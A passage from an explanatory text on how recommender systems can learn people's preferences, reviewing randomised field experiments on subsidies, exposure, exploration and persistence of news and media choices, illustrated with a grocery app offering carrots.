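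Kremer and Miguel also found that parents were much more likely to accept treatment if many others at their school did. Without the randomised design, this would have looked like proof that contact with treated families makes people keener on treatment. The link probably came from something the families shared, such as an energetic headmaster. The same error could affect recommenders that predict one household's choices from those of similar households.

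Some products bring the bad news too early. Chlorine for drinking water tastes unpleasant from the first glass, but a bottle lasts only about a month, which is too short for a mother to tell whether her children have had less diarrhoea. In an earlier draft of the bed net study, posted in 2012, Dupas modelled products of this kind. Users learn the trouble almost immediately and the benefit only gradually, through noisy signals such as whether a child falls ill. If $\pi$ is the chance that the product works, a working product gives a benefit of 1, and the trouble of use is $c$, the expected payoff from using it today is

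$$\pi - c.$$

Suppose a family values chlorine at 1 if it works, thinks there is a 40% chance that it does, and expects the unpleasantness of the taste to be 0.2. Using it seems worthwhile, with a net value of +0.2. If the unpleasantness turns out to be 0.5, the net value falls to −0.1, and a family that considers only today's value will stop. This may be too early, because a few more months of use might have convinced the family that chlorine works. The subsidy then gets chlorine into more homes without teaching anyone much about its benefits. If people instead overestimated the trouble of using a product, as they probably did with the Olyset, they keep using it long enough to discover its benefits.

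The evidence on chlorine that Dupas reviews fits this account. In a Zambian experiment, raising the price from 300 to 800 kwacha cut the share of households that bought a bottle from 80% to 50%, but the share that bought and used it stayed at about 30%. The lower price mostly added buyers who did not treat their water. In Kenya, mothers who received one free bottle were no more likely than others to be using chlorine two years later, although repeated free supplies seemed to raise long-run use.

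### Free medicines in Uganda and free stoves in Senegal

A well-known painkiller is useful for testing anchoring because people have almost nothing to learn about it. In *Short-term subsidies and seller type*, Fischer, Karlan and colleagues (2019) used Panadol for this test in northern Uganda, and also studied two other medicines. Elyzole, a deworming drug, has unpleasant side effects, so they expected trying it to put people off. Zinkid, a new treatment for childhood diarrhoea, seemed likely to surprise people pleasantly.

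Sellers went door to door in 120 villages, giving medicines away in half of them and charging in the other half. About ten weeks later, a different company sold the same products in all the villages. Purchase rates were lower in the villages that had received free medicines, by 9.1 percentage points for Panadol, 12.0 for Elyzole and 5.3 for Zinkid, though the difference for Zinkid was not statistically significant. The drop may have been smaller for Zinkid because good news about the product partly offset anchoring to the free price, but the differences between products could also be due to chance.

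Free Panadol is unlikely to have made people like painkillers less, but it may have led them to expect more giveaways. Among people who declined to buy on the later visit, 10.4% of those in the free villages said that they or people they knew had been given the product before, compared with 2.2% in the other villages. In a separate survey, people in the free villages were also 13 percentage points more likely to expect similar products to be free in future. Waiting for the next giveaway is a sensible response to that expectation, and it would lower sales much as anchoring would. Leftover supplies do not seem to explain the drop in sales, at least for Panadol and Elyzole, since the free villages had no more of the distributed tablets left than the other villages.

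The study has several weaknesses, most of which Fischer and colleagues discuss. To keep the visits natural, sellers made only one attempt to find each person. They reached 3,879 of the 5,667 households on their lists in the first round and 2,887 of those in the second. Advance flyers mentioned a "sale" in some villages and a "distribution" in others, which may have affected who stayed at home. When the researchers treated every household they had missed as a non-buyer, the drop remained significant only for the three products combined. They also had no records from drug shops or clinics, so a family that liked its free Zinkid and bought more in town would have counted as a lost customer. Because the study compared a free first offer with a paid one, it can't show whether a free trial is worse than no offer at all.

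When sellers charged for Zinkid, the unfamiliar medicine, 46% of households bought it if the seller was a non-profit organisation and 30% if it was a company, though the price and the information about the medicine were the same. There was no such difference for the better-known products. A voucher from a local clinic might therefore be more effective than an app's own advertisement at getting a wary household to try something new.

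Bensch and Peters (2020), in *One-Off Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption*, returned to households in Senegal that had received a free improved cookstove in a randomised trial in 2009. The households had used the stoves intensively, and six years later, when they could actually buy another one, they were willing to pay no less than households that had never had a free stove. Six years, unlike ten weeks, may be long enough for people to stop thinking of stoves as free. People had also used the stoves for years, whereas a strip of Panadol lasts a few days.

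### What a preference learner can conclude from a trial

Suppose the app sends the household a free bag of carrots and the household never orders another. The app can calculate how much this should change its mind. Let $h$ be the chance that the free bag gives the household enough experience to know whether it likes carrots. If it knows that it does, it reorders with probability $b$. If it knows that it does not, it never reorders. If it still doesn't know, it reorders with a small probability $q$. Seeing no reorder multiplies the odds that it would like carrots by

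$$\frac{1 - hb - (1-h)q}{1 - (1-h)q}.$$

If $b$ is 0.6, $q$ is 0.05 and $h$ is 0.8, the multiplier is about 0.52. After a failed trial, an app that started at even odds should lower its estimate of the chance that the household would like carrots to 34%. But if many free bags rot in the fridge, or one bag is too little to judge by, $h$ might be only 0.2, and the chance then falls only to 47%. A reorder is much more informative, raising the chance to 98% if $h$ is 0.8 and to 80% even if $h$ is 0.2.

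Anchoring weakens the evidence further, because it makes people who like carrots less willing to pay for them. If it halves $b$ to 0.3, the app should put the probability that the household likes carrots at 43% after no reorder, instead of 34%. No reorder is also weaker evidence if the app checks before the household has run out, or if the household now buys its carrots at a market. An app that ignores these possibilities will be too quick to conclude that people dislike what it gave them.

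A record of free bags sent therefore does not show whether a trial was useful. The household has to cook the carrots, and more than once if the first dinner is a poor guide. Several small bags over a month would probably work better than one large sack. The drawback of a longer trial is that it gives the household time to develop a new taste as well as to discover one it already had.

The household also has to be able to afford the ordinary price. Dupas notes that people gain nothing from learning about a product if they expect it to cost more than they can afford once the subsidy ends. Such a household might enjoy the free carrots and never order more. Asking whether it cooked them, and whether it would buy them at half the price, would give the app more information than sending another free bag.

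## Running a randomised exposure experiment

When a household reorders carrots after receiving a free bag, the app's operators can't tell whether it would have bought them anyway. Carrots may have come into season, or a child may have started eating them at school. A randomised experiment addresses this problem by choosing at random which households receive the bag. With enough households, the two groups will be much alike in every other way, so a clear difference in what they buy later is probably due to the bag.

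### What to randomise

An experimenter can randomise what people see, what they pay, whether they get an incentive to try something, or what the catalogue contains.

| What chance decides | In the grocery app | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Half the households see carrots on the home screen | The effect of seeing carrots |
| Price | Vouchers set the price of a bag anywhere from zero to $1 | How many households buy at each price, and how a cheap first bag affects later demand |
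| Encouragement | Everyone can buy carrots, but half the households get a discount or a reward for trying them | The effect of the incentive and, with extra assumptions, of trying carrots |
| Catalogue | The depot supplies carrots to half the villages | The effect of having carrots available |

None of these designs makes anyone cook carrots. The households that use a voucher are probably the ones that already fancied carrots, so comparing them with households that ignored it would bring back the original problem. The safe comparison is between all the households that received a voucher and all those that did not, whatever they did next. Statisticians call the difference the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the extra share of households that tried carrots gives the effect of trying them:

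$$\text{effect of trying} = \frac{Y_1 - Y_0}{D_1 - D_0}$$

Here $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the later purchase rates with and without a voucher, and $D_1$ and $D_0$ are the shares that tried carrots. Suppose vouchers raise the share that tries carrots from 5% to 35%, and the later purchase rate from 10% to 10.6%. The estimated effect of trying carrots on the later purchase rate is 0.006/0.30, or 2 percentage points. This estimate applies only to households that tried carrots because of the voucher. It is valid only if the voucher affects later purchases solely by getting people to try carrots, which would be false if people anchored on the discounted price.

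Many people assigned to a treatment may never be exposed to it. In the sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, only 18.5% of users in the treatment group received a reminder video, compared with 2.3% in the control group. The campaign boosted these videos only in the early hours and stopped once a user had received one. If the videos caused the whole 2.18% rise in use, the effect on people who received one because of the campaign was about six times as large, or 13% of an average user's time. Such a large effect from one clip of under thirty seconds is more plausible if the recommender changed the rest of the feed afterwards, as Luo and colleagues argue.

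### Separating seeing from trying

To separate the effect of seeing carrots from the effect of trying them, the app needs at least three groups. One sees no carrots, another sees them at the ordinary price, and a third sees them at that price and also gets a free bag. Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of seeing carrots, and comparing the second and third gives the additional effect of the free bag. The app also has to find out how many households cooked the free carrots. A fourth group could get free tins of the same value, in case any gift makes people shop more.

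Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) made a similar three-way comparison on MovieLens in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, but they separated being exposed to a film from having it recommended. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into sets of three with similar predictions. Within each set, they randomly assigned one film to be a control, one to be "exposure-only" and one to be eligible for recommendation.

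When users visited the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films from the last two groups. For each film they had not seen, users said what rating they expected to give it and how certain they were. The home page then recommended eight films, all from the eligible group. The experiment lasted about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users.

| Group of films | Watched, by the stricter measure | Watched, by ratings alone |
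|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure-only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Eligible for recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

These figures cover sets in which the survey or the home page had shown at least one film. Ratings alone probably exaggerate the effect of exposure, because the survey prompted people to rate films they had seen long before. The stricter measure requires evidence that the person watched the film during the experiment. By that measure, seeing a film's title and poster made little difference to the chance of watching it, while a recommendation more than doubled it.

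Aridor and colleagues attribute much of that difference to information, but the survey answers give this only modest support. Recommendation did not reduce people's uncertainty on average. Among the most uncertain people, uncertainty fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from one end of that scale to the other changes the chance of watching by about 3 percentage points, so a shift of 0.02 would explain less than a tenth of a percentage point. They note that this test is conservative, because people who had already watched a film dropped out of the repeat survey about it.

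Recommended films were also easier to look up, because they appeared on the home page with a link and a predicted rating, whereas the survey had no links. Recommendation raised the chance that someone opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while exposure alone had no effect. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of being told that a film is good from the effect of being able to look it up easily. In a later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) still conclude that information matters more than bringing films to people's attention, particularly for less experienced consumers. That would be encouraging for constrained users, but even the less experienced participants had rated more than 100 films.

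Randomising films within each person's list is efficient, because everyone serves as their own comparison. But a recommended film may have replaced another film the person would have watched that evening, so the result doesn't show that people watched more. Learning can also spread between options. Aridor and colleagues found some evidence that watching a film made people more certain about similar ones. If a household received carrots and the app used spinach as the control, a good carrot dinner might lead the household to buy more spinach too, and the experiment would understate the benefit.

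Other researchers can study the same questions with *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), which combines people's expectations about unseen films with logs of what the site recommended. It also records which survey questions people skipped, so researchers can check who chose not to answer.

### Choosing the unit

The unit is what is randomly assigned to a group, such as a person, a household or a village. Two people who share a kitchen should be in the same group, since both will eat the carrots. If neighbours share food, or if one group's orders could empty the depot, villages are better units.

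The unit of randomisation should also match the unit on which the outcome is measured. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in late 2025 on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform. The experiment randomised recruiters but measured whether users left the platform, so the same user could encounter both versions of the recommender. Such mixing usually makes two versions look more alike than they are.

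A harder problem in experiments on exploration is interference, where one group's treatment affects the other group's results. Suppose the app explores for half its households, and they discover that a new farm's carrots are excellent. Their purchases enter the shared data, and the recommender starts to show those carrots to everyone. The control group then benefits without having received the bad suggestions that came with exploring, so exploration may look useless or even harmful.

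Su and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the content as well as the users. Each group of users received recommendations only from its own randomly chosen part of the catalogue, and the researchers often kept all of one provider's videos in the same part. They also kept the proportions equal, so that 5% of users explored 5% of the videos, because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would hardly have changed it.

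In the exploring group, the system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. A video lost access to those slots once it passed a set number of positive interactions, such as likes, and the researchers counted only the interactions it earned afterwards. Over seven days, exploration raised the number of videos that passed 100 further positive interactions by 119%, and the number that passed 1,000 by 59%. Over three months, it raised the numbers that passed 10,000, 1 million and 10 million by 48%, 51% and 54%. Exploration therefore seems to have found potential hits as well as minor successes. Part of the growth came from video makers in the exploring group, who went on to produce more videos that attracted an audience.

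To find out whether a larger stock of successful videos benefits users, Su and colleagues removed random content in a separate four-week experiment, and the number of satisfied daily users fell by a growing margin. The researchers infer that exploration, by adding successful videos, should have the opposite effect. That is plausible, but adding new videos may not simply reverse the effect of removing familiar ones. The neural linear bandit trial is more direct evidence, since satisfaction rose among the people for whom the system explored. However, both experiments relied on a model's predictions of who was satisfied.

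Other platforms have since adopted the joint split. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) used it at Kwai, a short-video platform, to measure effects on video creators. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live test in which a new method increased the number of items that could be recommended while showing people fewer exploratory items, and satisfaction with the exploratory items rose.

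*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) considers and rejects the joint split for Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Dividing every type of content across several parts of the site would cost too much. A group that sees only a fraction of the catalogue can't show how people would respond to all of it. The smaller catalogue would also make the site worse for those users, which limits how many experiments a company can run at once.

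Pinterest instead keeps one group of users on content created before the experiment began, while everyone else also gets newer content. It randomly removes an equal amount of the second group's content so that the group doesn't benefit merely from having more to choose from. In 2025, new content raised successful shopping visits, as Pinterest defines them, by 18.5%. The gain from new content in successful visits of all kinds was 24% larger than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. Gudmundsson and colleagues credit their exploration system with the larger gains. But the comparison between years was not randomised, and the new content itself may have been better in 2025.

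All these tests concern item exploration, so a grocery app could pass them by finding buyers in town for a new brand of crisps, even if the village household kept buying tinned food.

### Choosing the outcome and the length

The experimenter should choose the main outcome before the test starts, because someone who checks twenty outcomes will probably find one that improved by chance. Purchases at the ordinary price are a better measure of what people want than clicks on a picture of carrots, which show curiosity, especially if the app also asks what people buy elsewhere. The app can also ask households how much they expect to like carrots before the trial, as the MovieLens survey did, and then how much they like them after each dinner. A jump in liking after the first dinner would suggest preference discovery, while a slow rise could mean that a new taste is forming or that the cook is improving.

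Most companies end their experiments too early to see a gradual increase. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites earlier evidence from 13 organisations that most experiments last two weeks or less. Its industry participants agreed that they could not run tests long enough to observe the outcomes their companies care about most, so they usually extrapolate from short ones. But at least seven platforms run some tests for three months or more, and Facebook ran one on notifications for over a year.

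Extrapolation is risky because of novelty effects, in which people respond to something only because it is new. Watching one group over time won't identify these effects reliably, since a fall in carrot sales after six weeks might be due to the start of summer. A better method is to start showing carrots to different random groups at different times and compare the groups in the same week. The table gives invented purchase rates for week 10.

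| Group | Starts seeing carrots | If the novelty wears off | If people learn to like or use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Week 1 | 11% | 17% |
| Late | Week 10 | 15% | 12% |
| Control | Never | 10% | 10% |

All three groups are in the same season, so the difference between the early and late groups comes from nine weeks of experience. If the early group buys less than the late one, its interest has probably faded, though its members may also have plenty of carrots left in the freezer.

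A washout period, the time after an exposure or incentive ends when the experimenter measures lasting effects, helps with both problems. During this period, all the groups see the same screen and pay the same price. It should be long enough for households to use up what they have and face several ordinary decisions about whether to buy more. A few weeks may be enough for carrots, but a washout for Olyset bed nets would have to run for years because the nets last that long.

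The recommender needs a washout too, since the sleep-reminder campaign lasted only about a week but seems to have changed people's feeds for longer. A household might keep buying carrots after a trial because it likes them, or because the app now shows them first. To find out which, the app could exclude purchases made during the trial from the recommender's data for a random half of the treated households. If both halves keep buying carrots, the households themselves have probably changed. If only the half whose trial purchases were included keeps buying them, the app is sustaining the purchases.

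### How many people an experiment needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the purchase rate without the treatment and $p_1$ is the rate with it. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the treatment does nothing, and 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. To detect a rise from 10% to 12%, the app needs about 3,800 households in each group.

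That assumes everyone in the treatment group tries the carrots. If only 30% of those who get an incentive try them, and nobody in the control group does, the average rise shrinks from 2 points to 0.6. Because the formula squares the difference, the app needs about 1/0.3², or 11, times as many households, about 43,000 in each group. (Recalculating with the new rates gives about 40,000.) With a gap in exposure as small as the sleep-reminder campaign's, it would need 38 times as many.

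Suppose only 600 households live in the villages where the app has never shown fresh food. With 300 in each group and everyone trying the carrots, the experiment has about a 12% chance of detecting a rise in the purchase rate from 10% to 12%. Finding no significant effect would therefore provide almost no information. A significant rise would exaggerate the effect, because with groups this small a difference has to reach about 5 points to be significant, two and a half times the true effect. The experiment has 80% power only if the carrots raise the purchase rate from 10% to about 18%. If 30% of households try them, the rate among those households would have to reach about 36% for the same power.

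A larger experiment across the whole app would not necessarily help. If the villages have 0.5% of the app's customers, a test with 43,000 households in each group would include only about 430 village households across both groups, and the result would mostly reflect other customers.

Increasing the share of people who try the option usually helps more than adding a few households. If a small free bag delivered to the door raised that share from 30% to 60%, the app experiment would need about 11,000 households in each group instead of 43,000. Dupas could learn from 1,120 households partly because her prices moved bed net purchases from 7% to 98%. Assigning whole villages increases the number of households needed. With $m$ households in each village and a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbours' purchases, the experiment needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many households. For 20 households per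 village and a correlation of 0.05, that nearly doubles the number.

Even 600 households are enough to answer some useful questions. If 90 of the 300 that receive free carrots cook them, the app's operators can be fairly confident that between 25% and 35% of similar households would do the same. They can also ask the other 210 why they didn't cook theirs.

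## Testing whether changed choices last

Suppose 90 households cook their free carrots, and three months later 40 of them are still buying carrots at the ordinary price, far more than in a control group. As with any reorder, this could reflect discovery, a new taste or a routine. Or the app may have added carrots to their list of regular items, so buying them takes one tap and leaving them out takes several. The app would then have changed their circumstances, possibly without changing their tastes.

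Two experiments on news followed people after the incentive ended, when both the old and new options were available, and got opposite results. A third, on social media, helps explain how a change can last after its cause is gone.

### Students who got past the censors

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. (They are not the researchers who ran the Taobao survey.) According to the 2018 draft of their paper, they recruited 1,807 students and set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get round China's blocks. They gave a random two thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to such a tool. Separately, they encouraged a random two thirds to read foreign news for the first four months.

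Access alone changed very little. Only 53% of the students who received it without encouragement activated the tool, despite six reminders, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. The students had noticed the offer, since 86% of those who won a video-streaming subscription at the same time activated it within a week. Active users spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, much of it on Google and YouTube. Months later, they still showed no sign of becoming more interested in the news.

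For the first two months, the encouragement consisted of newsletters that told students about blocked sites, including the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and explained that domestic outlets often reported sensitive events differently. Students hardly responded. Over the next two months, the researchers sent four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers that were easy to find only on that edition's front page. Among encouraged students who had activated the tool, average reading time rose to 5.6 minutes a week.

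The students kept reading after the quizzes stopped. Over the remaining 14 months, they spent 4.4 minutes a week more on the site than students with access alone. Chen and Yang report this as a 425% increase, so the access-only group must have averaged about one minute a week and the encouraged group about 5.4, almost as much as during the quizzes. This is a short time, though paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on the newspaper's website.

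The students also read more when there was more to learn. They visited at a fairly steady rate, but their reading time was 157% above average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, and 180% above average when Donald Trump spoke to the president of Taiwan. The steady visits could be a habit, but the longer reading in those weeks is harder to explain as one.

In the American Economic Association's summary of the study, Yang concludes, "We need to tell people where to look." The newsletters did that, and they had little effect until the quizzes gave students a reason to look. But every encouraged student received the newsletters first, so the experiment can't show whether the quizzes would have worked without them.

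The tool was also still free during those 14 months, whereas a household whose free carrots have run out has to pay for the next bag. The students faced a similar choice at the end of the experiment, when the researchers offered to renew the tool for $4.50 a month, compared with a usual price of $25. About 23% of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid, while fewer than 1% of the control group bought a subscription. The first group's willingness to pay for access had also risen by $1.05 a month, or 34%. But some students may have wanted the tool for something other than news. Nearly 21% of the access-only students also wanted to keep their access, presumably for search, social media and entertainment.

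Chen and Yang's explanation is that students had underestimated foreign news. After reading it, they trusted foreign outlets more and expected to learn more from them. Students who received the newsletters and quizzes but no tool didn't change their views of the media, so the researchers' apparent endorsement probably didn't cause the change. In Chen and Yang's bandit model, a student who expects little from an untried source never visits it, so she never finds out she was wrong. The same error occurred with carrots when the app learned its prior from households that couldn't buy any.

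Chen and Yang acknowledge that their experiment wasn't designed to separate learning from habit. Visiting a foreign news site for the first time may also take a mental effort that later visits don't. In that case, the students could have known the site's value all along and needed the $2.50 only to make the first visit.

### Fox viewers who were paid to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried something similar with regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). They recruited 763 people who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox's prime-time programmes a week, then randomly chose about 40% and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. For nearly four weeks before the 2020 presidential election, these viewers averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The researchers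 used weekly quizzes to check that they were watching.

The two channels covered different facts as well as different opinions. According to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, CNN spent 10,251 words on the severity of COVID-19 while Fox spent 709. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that after the switch, the viewers became 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They also became more aware of bias at Fox.

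Three days after the payments ended, the differences were still substantial. Lempinen reports that two months later, the viewers had almost completely returned to their earlier viewing habits and opinions.

The evidence that viewers returned to Fox is clearer than the evidence that they returned to their earlier opinions. Kalla told the Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, although many of the effects appeared to have dissipated. With about 305 viewers in one group and 458 in the other, a difference between two percentages near 50% has a standard error of about 3.7 points, before any adjustment for earlier answers. If a 6-point shift halved every month, the 1.5 points left after two months would be too small for a sample of this size to distinguish from zero. The two researchers have since published the experiment in the *Journal of Politics* (2025), according to the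 summary *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

The opinions may have faded because the viewers went back to their favourite channel, rather than because they forgot what they had seen. Broockman and Kalla argue that a favourite channel "replenishes" its viewers' beliefs every time they watch. To test this, researchers would have to keep some viewers away from both channels after the experiment, which would be hard to arrange before an election.

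People may have returned to Fox, despite trusting it less, because their opinion of CNN had not risen. Suppose a viewer rated an evening of Fox at 8 and an evening of CNN at 2, and a month of CNN lowered Fox to 7 but left CNN at 2. She would still choose Fox. Similarly, a household that finds tinned vegetables duller after a month of carrots may keep buying tins because it still prefers them to carrots.

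This result is slightly surprising given *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* (2021), which links survey answers to web-browsing records and finds that Americans are hostile to the other party's news sources even though they rarely encounter them. It argues that much of this hostility rests on inaccurate stereotypes, and that exposure that challenges the stereotypes can improve people's ratings of these sources. A month of election coverage may have done little to challenge what Fox viewers already thought of CNN.

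### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of the social media platform X could choose between two feeds. The chronological one showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic one added posts from other accounts, reordered everything and hid some of it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the experiment.

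Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Party loyalties did not change. Among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on views.

This asymmetry is probably not due to a failure to detect a small change. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the index would have moved by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.017, with a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, calculated from the reported p-value.

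Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the explanation is the accounts people follow. Switching the algorithm on raised the share who followed at least one conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, the chronological feed would also have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than if the users had never tried the algorithm. Returning to the chronological setting would therefore not have restored a user's old feed. In the other half of the experiment, people who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before.

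The same explanation would fit earlier experiments on Facebook. Switching off its algorithm in 2020 had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but leaving the platform in 2018 reduced polarisation. People who leave also stop seeing posts from accounts they chose to follow.

A longer list of followed accounts may not reflect a changed preference. The users chose those accounts, which is some evidence that they wanted the posts. But following an account takes one tap, and its posts then keep arriving without any further decision. Similarly, a household that once added carrots to a weekly order may keep receiving them without choosing them again.

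The study has other limits as evidence about lasting choices. Gauthier and colleagues measured users' views at the end of the seven weeks and report no later follow-up, so they infer persistence by comparing different people. Those who had picked the chronological feed may have wanted more control, for instance, and reacted differently to the algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it can't rule out differences in personality. The algorithm brought in unfamiliar accounts, but it also narrowed what users saw by cutting the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. X can also change its algorithm at any time, so the political direction of the effect in the summer of 2023 may not hold at other times.

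A direct test would turn the intervention on and then off for the same people, and survey them again some weeks later. Before that survey, researchers would choose a random half of the participants and, with their permission, remove the accounts added during the trial, to see whether those accounts were sustaining the change.

### Could repetition alone explain it?

Besides discovery, the main explanation for a changed choice is the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more just from encountering it repeatedly, even if they learn nothing useful about it. If this explanation is right, the household had no hidden taste for carrots, and might have come to like something else just as much after being shown it twenty times.

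The two news experiments offer a rough test of whether liking grows with the amount of exposure. If it did, the Fox viewers should have changed more than the Beijing students. The viewers watched over 20 hours of CNN in total, while the students read the *New York Times* for less than an hour on average during the two months of quizzes. Yet the students kept reading, and the viewers did not even rate CNN more highly.

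This is evidence against a simple version of the effect, in which more repetition always increases liking, but it doesn't rule out the effect altogether. The newspaper was new to many of the students, whereas Fox viewers already knew of CNN and probably had firm opinions about it. Familiarity may increase liking more for something people have no opinion about than for something they dislike.

Better evidence is that the students later spent more time on the website in weeks when it carried more censored news. Familiarity might have made them trust the site more, but it wouldn't particularly explain this pattern, which fits people who had learned what the site was useful for. They may also have grown fond of it, and the experiment can't show how much each effect contributed.

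The grocery app could run a proper test by separating repetition from experience. One group would see a picture of carrots at every visit for two months. Another would see the picture twice and receive two small bags to cook. If ratings rose equally in both groups, repetition alone would be a good explanation. If they rose only in the second, the households must have needed something the picture didn't provide, such as the taste or a recipe that worked.

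### Why the students kept reading and the viewers went back

| Group | What changed | How long the incentive or assignment lasted | Time observed afterwards | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with access only | Uncensored internet, free | No incentive to read news | None, as there was no incentive to end | Read almost no foreign news |
| Students with access and encouragement | The same, with newsletters and quizzes | 4 months | 14 months | Kept reading |
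| Fox viewers | Payment to watch CNN | Nearly 4 weeks | 2 months | Mostly went back to Fox |
| X users new to the algorithm | Posts from accounts they did not follow | 7 weeks | None | Followed more conservative accounts |
| X users who left the algorithm | Chronological feed | 7 weeks | None | Kept following similar accounts |

The size of the incentive doesn't explain why the students kept reading and the viewers stopped watching. A student could earn $10 from all four quizzes, while a Fox viewer earned about $87 a week at the average rate of viewing. The larger payment led to far more exposure, but the change still faded.

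What the new option replaced seems to matter more. Students could read a newspaper for five minutes a week without changing the rest of their routine, and their main source of news was still domestic social media. The Fox viewers had been watching 14 hours a week, so an hour of CNN in the evening replaced an hour of Fox. Once the payments ended, they had to give up a programme they enjoyed each evening they watched CNN. If this is right, households should be more likely to keep eating carrots as an extra side dish than as a replacement for sweetcorn. The app could test that by sending some households a box with carrots added and others a box of the same size with carrots in place of some of the tins.

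The students had also lacked easy access to the newspaper, because China's censors blocked it and few students had paid to get round the block. Fox viewers could have switched to CNN on any evening, so many of them had probably considered it and decided against it. Results from other fields fit this distinction. A subsidised trial seems to have raised later demand for a bed net that was not on sale locally, while new supermarkets hardly changed the diets of people who already shopped at other supermarkets. Chlorine for drinking water is a partial exception, because one free bottle didn't lead to lasting use.

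Chen and Yang's experiment offers some support from within a single study. The effects on students' knowledge and attitudes were largest among those with few other sources of uncensored information, such as students from disadvantaged backgrounds. This is encouraging for constrained users, although it doesn't show how long the students kept reading.

Displacement and earlier access are only plausible explanations, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. The students were undergraduates, many of them at one of China's best universities, while the Fox viewers had an average age of 54. The viewers also had committed political loyalties and were asked to watch the other side's coverage during an election. A larger set of trials might show which of these differences matter.

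In Beijing, though, free access to an unblocked internet led to almost no foreign news reading over 18 months, even though students had lacked this option before and some turned out to value it. If the researchers had tested only free access, they could easily have concluded that students didn't want foreign news. This is the most useful result of the three experiments for a preference learner, because it shows that people can ignore a free option for more than a year, while similar people will keep using it after briefly being given a reason to try it.

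### Which patterns point to which explanation

For the households still buying carrots after three months, the app's operators would need to look at more than the number of orders.

| Explanation | Pattern that favours it | What could produce the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Ratings jump after the first dinner or two, up for some households and down for others | A first recipe that went unusually well or badly |
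| Formation through repetition | Ratings climb slowly with each exposure, even among people who only see the option | A cook who gets better with practice |
| Habit | Orders continue at the same time each week although ratings have not risen | A household that has always liked carrots and shops on Fridays |
| Changed circumstances | Orders stop when someone resets the saved basket, the default or the price | A household that likes carrots only a little |

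The last row is the easiest to check by experiment. Suppose the app leaves some households' saved baskets alone and asks other households to build a new basket. Among treated households, 20% of those with saved baskets buy carrots in a given week, compared with 14% of those who build a new one. Among untreated households, 10% buy carrots in either case. The treatment then raises the share buying carrots by 10 percentage points when saved baskets are left alone, and 6 of those points are due to the saved basket. The other 4 are due to a change in the households themselves, which could be a taste, a routine or knowledge of how to cook carrots.

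When a new choice has become routine, interrupting it can help show whether people want it or are repeating it out of habit. If households don't go back to buying carrots after a fortnight's holiday, they had probably been buying them largely out of habit. If they choose carrots again when they restock an empty kitchen, they seem to want them. But some people who like carrots will forget to buy them, so the comparison needs a familiar product, such as the household's usual bread, to show how much any purchase drops after a break.

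Discovery and formation are harder to separate, because the same dinner can reveal a liking and strengthen it. Ratings taken before the trial can't distinguish them, since a low rating could be a wrong forecast or an accurate report of a taste that later changed. Operators can compare households that received one bag with households that received six. If both groups end up liking carrots equally, most of the change happened early, which favours discovery. If the second group likes them much more, it may have formed a taste, or it may have needed several dinners to discover that it liked them.

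Going back to an old choice is also ambiguous evidence of what people prefer. The Fox viewers had seen both channels and chose Fox, which is reasonable evidence that they preferred it, but they chose after years of Fox and only one month of CNN. Each evening back on Fox also strengthened the beliefs that had drawn them there. Similarly, a household that returns to tins after twelve weeks of carrots has tried both, but it has a cupboard full of tins and an app that chose what to show it based on two years of tin purchases.

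## Counting the costs and deciding when to stop

Even if the carrots were free, a household that goes back to tins after a twelve-week trial has cooked some dinners it enjoyed less than usual and probably thrown food away. An operator planning such a trial should estimate these losses beforehand and decide what result would end the trial.

### What exploration costs

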